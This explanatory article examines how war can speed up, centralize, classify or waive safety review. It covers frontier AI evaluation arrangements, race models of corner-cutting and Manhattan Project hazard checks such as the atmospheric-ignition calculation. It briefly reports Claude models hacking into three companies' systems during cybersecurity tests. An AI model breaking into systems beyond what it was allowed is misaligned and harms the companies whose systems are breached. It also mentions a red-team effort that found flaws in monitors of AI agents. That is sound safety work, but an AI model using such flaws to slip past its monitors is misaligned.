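# Wartime mobilization and the suspension of safety review for strategic technologies

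## What is safety review, and what can a war take away from it?

Wartime mobilization is the redirection of a country's industry, science and law to the needs of a war. Governments that mobilize have often built new technologies faster than in peacetime, under central command and in secret, and have let fewer people check them for danger. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Other examples involve military drugs and vaccines, aircraft, ships and emergency purchases. The subject became current again in 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran and the US defence department declared a "wartime approach" to artificial intelligence. This raised the question of who would still test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in a larger war.

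### Terms

Safety review is any organised check for dangerous faults, before or during the use of a technology, with some power to delay, change or stop the technology. For example, a mechanic's inspection of an airliner before departure counts as safety review if the mechanic can keep the plane on the ground, but not if the mechanic can only send the airline a note afterwards.

Independent evaluation is safety review by people who neither build the technology nor answer to those who need it delivered. A government inspector in a slaughterhouse is an everyday example. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) lists meat production alongside banking, nuclear power and drug manufacturing as industries where inspectors work on the premises. An inspector on the slaughterhouse's payroll is not independent, and neither is one whose superior has promised the army a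 shipment of beef by a set date.

External scrutiny is examination by outsiders such as legislators, courts, journalists and unaffiliated scientists, and it depends on published information. For example, a reporter might read a town's restaurant hygiene scores and ask why a failing kitchen is still open. The reporter has no right to enter the kitchen, so they could not write the story if the town stopped publishing scores.

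Closed review is safety review done entirely inside a secret project or a classified government process. For example, an air force might investigate the crash of a secret aircraft and show the findings only to officers with clearance, who may still ground the whole fleet.

A strategic technology is one that a government believes could decide a war or shift the balance of power. Advanced computer chips are an example. They run ordinary data centres, but the US government restricts their export. A technology counts as strategic even if the government is wrong about what it will do.

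### Four things a war can do to review

A government at war can speed up safety review, put it under one authority, make it secret, or waive it. It may be worried about the enemy's timetable or about spies, for example, but the four measures have different effects whatever the motive. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish those effects.

Suppose a company makes a fireproof coating for tents. In peacetime, its own laboratory spends four weeks checking that the coating resists flame. After that, a public institute spends eight weeks checking whether the coating gives off poisonous fumes. The institute publishes its results and can refuse to certify the coating. Then war breaks out, and the army wants tents.

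The institute could start its fume tests on the same day as the company's flame tests and finish everything in eight weeks instead of twelve. The same people would still do the same tests, and anyone could still read the results. This saves time without weakening the review, unless the danger is slow to appear. If the coating turns poisonous only after a year in the sun, eight weeks of testing won't show it, however many tests run at once.

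Or the army's supply command could take over both the laboratory and the institute. Every measurement would continue as before, but the head of the institute would report to the general who needs the tents, so the evaluation would no longer be independent. The takeover may also improve some things, because a single commander can order the company to hand over a formula that it used to keep from the institute.

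If the command instead leaves the institute alone and classifies its report, the testing may be as thorough as ever, but a university chemist can no longer read the report and notice that the institute measured the wrong gas.

The last possibility is a waiver, a formal decision that a rule need not be followed in a given case. The minister signs one for the fume test and publishes it in the official gazette. The decision is public, but without the test nobody knows whether the tents are poisonous.

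A soldier would rather sleep in the tent that the secret project tested than in the one that the open project left untested. Over a longer period the comparison is less clear, because any chemist in the country can learn from the published waiver which test is missing, and one of them may run it. Waiving a test and keeping the waiver secret is the combination to worry about, because then no outsider knows that the test is missing.

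The minister's power to sign depends on the kind of rule. A statutory requirement is a duty set by an act of the legislature, and officials cannot drop it on their own authority unless the act allows it. A ministry's own guideline or a company's promise does not have this protection.

### The layers of review for a frontier model

A frontier model can pass through six layers of review. The organisations involved include METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and their developers' risk reports; CAISI, the unit of the US standards institute NIST that tests frontier models; and CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Developers describe a model's tests and known risks in a document called a system card.

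| Layer | Who does the work | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The company that trains the model | Law in part: California makes large developers follow a published plan, but they choose the tests |
| Paid outside testers | Firms that the developer hires | Contract; Illinois law will require a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Non-profit evaluators | METR and similar groups | Goodwill, plus confidentiality terms |
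| Government institutes | CAISI and UK AISI | Goodwill, written down in voluntary agreements |
| Published system cards | The developer writes, anyone may read | Law in California, with redactions allowed |
| Academics and the press | University researchers, journalists | No right of access; they use released models and published documents |

Legal requirements are most extensive for what developers do and publish themselves. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable chance that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. A company may rewrite its framework if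 it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by saying so. Legislators had earlier planned to require independent audits from 2030, but they removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

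Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026 that goes further by requiring independent audits, which begin in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first state law to do so. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version one chamber passed to the other, the auditor's job is narrower than testing the model. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's duties, including the duty to follow its own framework.

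Both states allow exceptions that would apply more broadly in a war. Developers may redact whatever they must to protect US national security, and the definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from lawful federal government activity.

Europe has a comparable gap. Companies can meet the EU AI Act's duties for the most advanced models by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code agree to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. But Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Recital 24, the Act still covers a system that a company also sells for civilian purposes.

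Testers whom a developer pays are bound by their contract with it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) points out that outside evaluators usually get access because a company invites or hires them, and that the company controls the terms either way. Hiring creates a conflict of interest, and an invitation can come with limits on what the evaluator may report. Under the definition used here, a hired tester is independent only if the fee does not depend on the findings. The engrossed Illinois bill allows a developer to pay its auditor but prohibits making the payment depend on the result, and it prohibits either party from holding a financial interest in the other.

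The rest of safety review depends on developers' goodwill. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. No general law requires developers to give it access. OpenAI's safety framework promises work with third parties "when available and feasible", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 25 percent for its commitment to having outsiders repeat its evaluations. Voluntary access can still lead to useful findings. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and, as Charnock and colleagues report, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such access requires confidentiality. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly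 involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Access this deep is also rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party assessment as relying mostly on the same access the public has.

Government institutes are less sturdy than they look because they rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. CAISI, which official pages of autumn 2026 write as CAISSI, works through voluntary agreements and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, when NIST announced an expanded set of agreements. The British AI minister told Paul Sandle of Reuters in August 2026 that UK AISI sees almost every frontier model from Western companies before release,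 also under voluntary agreements, and that the government would consider regulation if the arrangement stopped working. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator with powers to compel access. Its July 2026 report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), describes UK AISI as technically excellent but reliant on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action.

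War adds a problem specific to these institutes. In peacetime, a government tester is independent of the developer and has little stake in whether the model is delivered. Once the government wants the model for its armed forces, the tester may ultimately answer to the customer. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department rather than the defence department, but the heads of both report to the president.

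Academics and journalists depend on what others disclose. Sandle's report that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests relied on information from Anthropic, which makes Claude. California and Illinois collect reports of serious incidents from developers, but both exempt those reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information.

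### The question, and what could answer it

Whether a war involving the leading AI powers would end independent evaluation, publication and outside scrutiny of frontier models could depend on the layer of review. A company can withdraw an invitation to METR within hours, and the courts and the press might never find out. Ending the Illinois audit would require changing the law, overriding it or finding an exception in it, which would probably leave a public trace.

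Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has a weakness. Histories of earlier wars record what governments did to review and what harm followed, but they concern other technologies. Statutes and regulations show what officials are allowed to drop, but not what they will drop. The American record of 2026, including changes to who could test models at all, concerns the right technology, but Iran is not a rival in building frontier models, so the record probably shows a milder case than a war between AI powers. There is no record of such a war, only reasoning from the incentives each side would face.

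Much of the evidence here is historical, and its main limit is that the cases are few and the well-known ones may not be typical. Suppose a historian finds five wartime projects with weakened review, none of which ended in catastrophe. Even if such projects ended in catastrophe 45 percent of the time, the chance of five clean results in a row would still be about one in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five good outcomes therefore cannot rule out a very high risk. The evidence is weaker still because projects from the same war and the same country are not independent trials.

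The sample is also biased because historians write about some projects more than others. If 200 wartime projects skipped a safety test and 10 ended badly, historians might write about all 10 but only 2 of the 190 that turned out fine. A reader of those histories would find disaster in 10 of 12 cases, when the real rate was 1 in 20. Histories can also understate the risk. Writers return to the Manhattan Project because it worked, and an accident in a project that stayed classified may not appear in any history.

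The cases in the following sections are not enough to estimate how likely war is to remove safety review. But one well-documented wartime project that kept its reviewers is enough to show that war does not always remove them. The cases can also show who removed a check, under what authority, and how long it took outsiders to find out.

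## Why do governments at war cut safety review, and when is that reasonable?

The main argument for cutting safety review in wartime is that delay also kills people. An army that waits three months for a tested mine detector will lose soldiers to mines while it waits, and those deaths matter as much as any that a faulty detector would have caused. The US defence department made a similar argument in 2026, when it declared that the risks of moving too slowly on AI outweighed those of imperfect alignment (AI systems pursuing aims that nobody intended).

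### The delay inequality

An inequality captures the argument. Skip a test if:

cost of delay per month × months of delay > chance of a grave fault × share of faults the test would catch × loss if the fault strikes

The left side is the loss caused by waiting. The right side is the loss the test prevents on average, assuming engineers fix whatever it finds. Both sides must be in the same unit, and we can use lives here.

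Suppose that testing the mine detector takes three months. There is a 5 percent chance that the detector has a serious fault, such as missing one type of mine. The test would catch such a fault 80 percent of the time, and an undetected fault would kill 100 soldiers before anyone traced the cause. The test would therefore save an average of four lives, and whether to run it depends on how many soldiers would die for lack of the detector during those three months.

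| Situation | Cost of waiting | Value of the test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet front, one death a month without the detector | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 | Test |
| Offensive, ten deaths a month | 10 × 3 = 30 | 4 | Skip |
| Offensive, but the fault would kill 10,000 | 30 | 0.05 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 400 | Test |
| Quiet front, but the test catches only 40 percent of faults | 3 | 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2 | Skip |

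A new explosive stored beside a port might kill 10,000 people, which a mine detector could hardly do. With a loss that large, the army should test the explosive even in the middle of an offensive, and even if the chance of a fault were only 0.4 percent. This matters because nobody knows the chance of a fault in a new technology very well before testing it.

In the last row, the army classifies the detector's design, so the outside specialists who would have spotted half of the faults never see it. An official who then calculates that the test is a waste of time is correct, but only because the design was classified. Clearing a few specialists to see the design might be a better remedy than dropping the test.

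A government can also choose something between a full test and none. During the offensive, a one-week test that caught only half of the faults would cause about 2.3 deaths through delay and prevent 2.5, so it would be barely worth running. A test that ran alongside production and delayed nothing would be worth running even if it caught very few faults.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The inequality gives a bad answer if the person using it leaves out part of the loss. Suppose 30 of the 100 deaths would occur in the country making the decision and the other 70 in a neutral neighbour. An official who counts only compatriots values the test at 1.2 lives instead of 4 and skips it even on the quiet front. Harm from cyberweapons can spread across borders in this way. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that criminals stole some from the US government and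 used them around the world.

AI companies have the same incentive in peacetime. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In its main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the companies' joint interest would stretch this to 69 months, even though it ignores losses to everyone outside the companies. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

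Averages are a poor guide when losses can't be undone. They are reasonable for a government that makes many small bets, because the good outcomes offset the bad ones. But a government that takes a 5 percent chance of national ruin 20 times has only a 36 percent chance of surviving all 20 (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Waiting usually keeps the choice open, since an army can still deploy the weapon next month but can't recall a pathogen that has escaped.

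Defenders of speed rightly reply that defeat may be permanent too, so the left side of the inequality should include it. If each month of delay raises the chance of defeat by one in a thousand, and defeat would kill a million people, each month of delay adds 1,000 expected deaths. A three-month test then adds 3,000 and isn't worth running even to prevent the fault that would kill 10,000. The decision now depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is a guess about the enemy.

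Officials may also consider only the harm from delay. A commander hears every day about soldiers who died waiting for equipment, while a fault that review might have caught is hypothetical and may appear only after the commander has moved to another post. An official who treats the risk of a fault as zero will skip every test that takes any time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Peacetime regulators have roughly the opposite bias, because the public blames them when a product kills people but seldom when people die waiting for a good product to be approved. Some wartime cuts may therefore correct excessive caution. These opposing biases are a reason to involve both kinds of official in the decision and not to put the reviewers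 under the commander.

### Mistaken races: the German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have guessed badly wrong about the enemy at least twice. German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, so physicists in Britain and America had reason to fear a German atomic bomb in 1939. In 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale bomb programme, partly because they expected a bomb to come too late to affect the war, but the Allies did not know this. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was consuming 0.4 percent of American national output (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

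Late that year the American intelligence operation Alsos reached Strasbourg and gathered evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after hearing the news. A writer in The New York Review of Books who had spoken with Rotblat knew of no other scientist who left at the news, and reported that security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest for telling colleagues the reason. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

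The early fear of a German bomb was mistaken but reasonable. By the end of 1944, however, the race that had justified the hurry was over, and officials should have sharply lowered their estimate of the harm from delay. Delay still mattered because the war against Japan continued. But the project kept going at full speed and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

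The "missile gap" was a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies also forecast rapid production. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, lists the previous year's forecasts of how many Soviet ICBMs would be ready on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force expected 200, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50.

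By mid-1961 the official estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers had fallen to between 50 and 100, and intelligence officials called even that "probably too high" in a document the State Department has since published. That September, after new evidence from the Soviet Union, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The text of the September estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), records a dissent from the head of Air Force intelligence, who still believed there were about 50. The true number may have been lower than any of these estimates. Emery-Xu and colleagues put it at four, compared with 40 American missiles. The highest estimates came from the Air Force, the service with the most to gain from them because it would operate America's own ICBMs.

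The Soviet threat was real. The September estimate also included 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of NATO targets in Europe, and a forecast of 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. But the United States continued its build-up even after correcting its mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues report more than 1,000 American ICBMs by 1965, so most of them came after the government learned it was ahead.

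In both cases secrecy slowed the correction. Rotblat could not tell colleagues why he was leaving, and the new missile estimate was top secret. Neither case shows that fear of a rival is usually mistaken. American officials made the opposite error about the Soviet atomic bomb, which came in 1949, years earlier than they expected. The two cases do support checking whether a race exists before giving up a test to win it, and checking again later.

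### A model of cutting corners

Even two rivals with accurate beliefs can push each other into risks that neither wants. Advocates of racing often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out and rejects this argument. Its main objections are that advocates overestimate the prize and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

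*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the best-known model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of disaster.

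A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

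The calculation is simplest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times the enmity. Against this, the cut makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at:

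safety level = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

Any result above 1 means complete safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

If all capabilities are public, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks. The formulas in the 2013 report give these chances of disaster for µ = 2:

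| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. More teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high µ). At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances. The race is always at least as safe when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, as when capabilities are known privately or publicly. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the other values. At µ = 1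 with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer, with a risk of 42 percent compared with 56 percent for private knowledge.

War would probably change several of these conditions at once. Suppose that five companies with public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5 become two secret national projects with an enmity of 1. The risk in the table falls from 45 to 33 percent, because having fewer teams lowers the risk by more than the added enmity raises it. In this model, then, mobilization does not always make a race more dangerous. But the model only covers enmity up to 1, and two countries at war might exceed that, each preferring a shared disaster to the other's victory.

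The model also leaves out much of this subject. Nobody outside the teams inspects anything, and each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, so teams cannot add safety without losing speed, for example by running tests in parallel. The race happens once, and teams cannot watch a rival and respond. Luck plays no part after the capabilities are fixed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that, in the model, a disaster hurts every team equally and people outside the race do not appear.

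### What later models change

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so in their model a better score raises a country's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises that chance. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 98 percent chance at 20. Countries cut more corners in decisive races because a small gain in speed is more likely to bring victory. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is high (above about 6 in the case they plot). Below that, openness helps because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. They interpret the missile gap this way, arguing that the United States built so fast because it believed it was behind and could not see the real Soviet numbers.

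In a model by Stafford and colleagues, countries can wait and learn how to make a technology safer before using it. A country that is far behind tends not to gamble, since cutting corners would hardly help it. A bitter enemy that is behind but close enough to win by taking a risk is more dangerous. Making the technology safer can also backfire, because countries may be tempted to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided.

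The result on information changes again if rivals can watch each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Getting ahead of safety research exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high enough, restraint can last without government intervention, because a firm that slows down protects itself. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint then requires each firm to notice quickly when the other speeds up. If new models stay hidden for long enough, a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts, and restraint breaks down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition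 between the United States and China.

Gan finds another benefit of openness. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out. Publication also reaches foreign rivals, so a government at war would be unlikely to allow it. The 2013 warning about too much information is therefore a poor general argument for secrecy. It applies best to a single, highly decisive race between bitter rivals, though a wartime government may see its situation that way.

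All of these models assume that decision-makers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave, using 338 participants who played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

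The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players were not officials, and their risks fell only on themselves. Still, their insensitivity to risk is a bad sign for the delay inequality, which works only if the people using it respond to the size of the danger.

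## How were dangers checked inside the Manhattan Project?

By 1945 the Manhattan Project employed most of the Americans who could have found a fault in an atomic bomb. Almost any review of its hazards was therefore closed review, done by the builders or by people who worked for them. This worked much better for some hazards than for others.

### How the project closed itself off

Physicists began keeping fission research secret before any government asked them to. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, urged colleagues to stop publishing on fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Fermi later gave way to a majority, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway. They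 found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep such a pact and expected to lose credit and funding if others broke it. Many scientists at the time also believed that ending open criticism would slow and corrupt science.

A second attempt to control publication, in the spring of 1940, succeeded. The physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee for the purpose, and editors of American journals began sending it any paper they were unsure about. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, released in August 1945, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary. Soon hardly any papers arrived, because most physicists had joined war work. That also removed the outsiders who might have reviewed their work. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, was ready to go further. In a letter of February 1942, which Wellerstein reproduces in *Documents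 from Restricted Data*, Bush suggested that if a bomb came close to working, the government should take in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

Before the project was closed to outsiders, officials had shown they could arrange an independent evaluation. In 1941 the head of the government's uranium committee wanted an impartial review, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed a panel that wrote three reports by November. Bush also had a British assessment that the panel had not seen, so each could check the other. Both addressed whether a bomb was feasible and worth the money, but nobody commissioned a similar review of its dangers.

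The exchange with Britain also corrected technical mistakes. For two years the Americans overlooked the type of uranium bomb that would work, until the British pointed it out. The Americans in turn told the British that they had been wrong to reject graphite as a material for reactors. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that German physicists made the same mistake about graphite and never found it. Fermi had measured graphite correctly, but Szilard had persuaded American physicists to withhold that result, among others. The secrecy was meant partly to keep the enemy from correcting its errors, but it could also leave errors uncorrected at home wherever no second team was checking.

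President Roosevelt demanded "absolute secrecy" in March 1942, and General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took command that September, enforced it through compartmentalization. Workers learned only what their own jobs required, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly talks where senior scientists could discuss one another's problems, so physicists there could check one another's work, which was much harder for staff elsewhere.

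Congress knew even less. Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", as Wellerstein (2013) reports in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds. Bush had guessed a total of $400 million, but the project eventually spent about $2 billion. Leaders later told a few legislators the secret so that they would approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. When Representative Albert Engel threatened in February 1945 to attack the budget and air the rumours in public, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, still refused to explain. Engel backed down, and Senator Harry Truman's inquiries got no further. Project leaders had particular reason to fear Congress because, Wellerstein notes, it could have cut off the money, whereas German knowledge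 of the bomb probably could not have stopped the work.

Secrecy kept the project hidden from Congress more effectively than from spies. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently careless talk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Soviet agents obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and Wellerstein concludes that secrecy shut out Congress and the American public but not Stalin. Ord considers secrecy more effective, because withholding the graphite result probably left Germany dependent on a Norwegian heavy-water plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. But Ord also notes that Soviet physicists had published a correct graphite measurement in a prominent journal, which the Germans apparently missed. The loss of external scrutiny is easier to establish than any advantage secrecy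 gave over the enemy.

### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley under Oppenheimer, and one of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Light nuclei can fuse at extreme temperatures and release energy. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released heated the surrounding air enough to fuse it too, the reaction might spread around the world. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* relates that Oppenheimer took the question to a superior, Arthur Compton, who drove them both to a lake to talk in private.

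Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion and a member of the Berkeley group, calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to react and found a reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos. This is Bethe's account, from a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

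The fullest early version of the argument is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after the first test. The wartime calculations probably resembled it. It treats the problem as an energy budget. A fire in the air can sustain itself only if:

energy gained from fusion per second > energy lost by radiation per second

The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, and loses it mostly through electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which radiate it away as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the next layer.

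Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose pessimistic assumptions. In one version, any two nuclei that touched would react. They also assumed that the energy from each reaction stayed where it was released. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was thinnest just above 100 billion degrees, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains. The three physicists found this uncomfortably low, according to a comment by Alex Wellerstein, the historian of nuclear secrecy, printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023).

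Their second argument was that no bomb could make enough air that hot. A ball of air at least 57 metres in radius would have to reach the dangerous temperature. By a rough calculation, the ball contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating them to about 100 billion degrees takes about 6 × 10³² MeV, the unit physicists use for nuclear energies. A kilogram of bomb material yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every atom splits. The bomb would therefore need to split more than 1,000 tonnes of material, whereas the plutonium core of a 1945 bomb weighed about six kilograms. In a public explanation, Bethe (1946) put the actual temperature of air around a bomb at roughly a million degrees, partly because the casing and other inert parts also have to heat up.

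The report still ended by calling for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller asked Breit's group to repeat the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the ocean. They found that it would require 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the ocean contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

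The chance of disaster is often given as three in a million. This figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. The figure deserves little weight. Bethe replied in the 1970s that no such probability had ever existed and that ignition was impossible. He also said that Compton had never seen the calculations. LA-602 compares energies and gives no odds. The number has also changed in retelling, and both of Horgan's articles report it as one in three million.

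Wellerstein suspects that Bethe made the matter sound more settled than it was in 1945. At the test, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Still, the project took the danger seriously, assigned highly qualified people to study it, and reported the result to someone who could have halted the work. According to Buck, Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

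Ord objects that nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations and that everyone inside wanted the bomb to go ahead. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem separately, or a "red team" could have been assigned to argue against the bomb. There was a case for this even if Bethe could be trusted. Suppose one calculation in 100 of this kind contains a serious error, and one such error in 1,000 hides a real catastrophe. The risk is then one in 100,000, however reassuring the calculation looks. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that amounts to 23,000 deaths on average. A second team would have been worth a considerable delay, and it need not have caused any, because three years passed between Teller's question and the test.

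Ord cites Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, as evidence that excellent physicists make such errors. Scientists at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 5 megatons. They assumed that only one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute energy. The other form, lithium-7, contributed more, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. They had spent much longer on this calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then.

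A threefold error in the fusion rate would have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6 but made little difference to the gap between six kilograms and a thousand tonnes. Bethe's answer was right by a wide margin, but no outsider could confirm it before the test. The public heard his reassurance only after the war, when Time reported his testimony to a Senate committee.

### Hanford's spare tubes

The chemical company DuPont used the physicists' ideas to build the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, which turned uranium into plutonium. DuPont raised the number of tubes for uranium fuel from the planned 1,500 per reactor to 2,004. Some scientists complained of excessive caution, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

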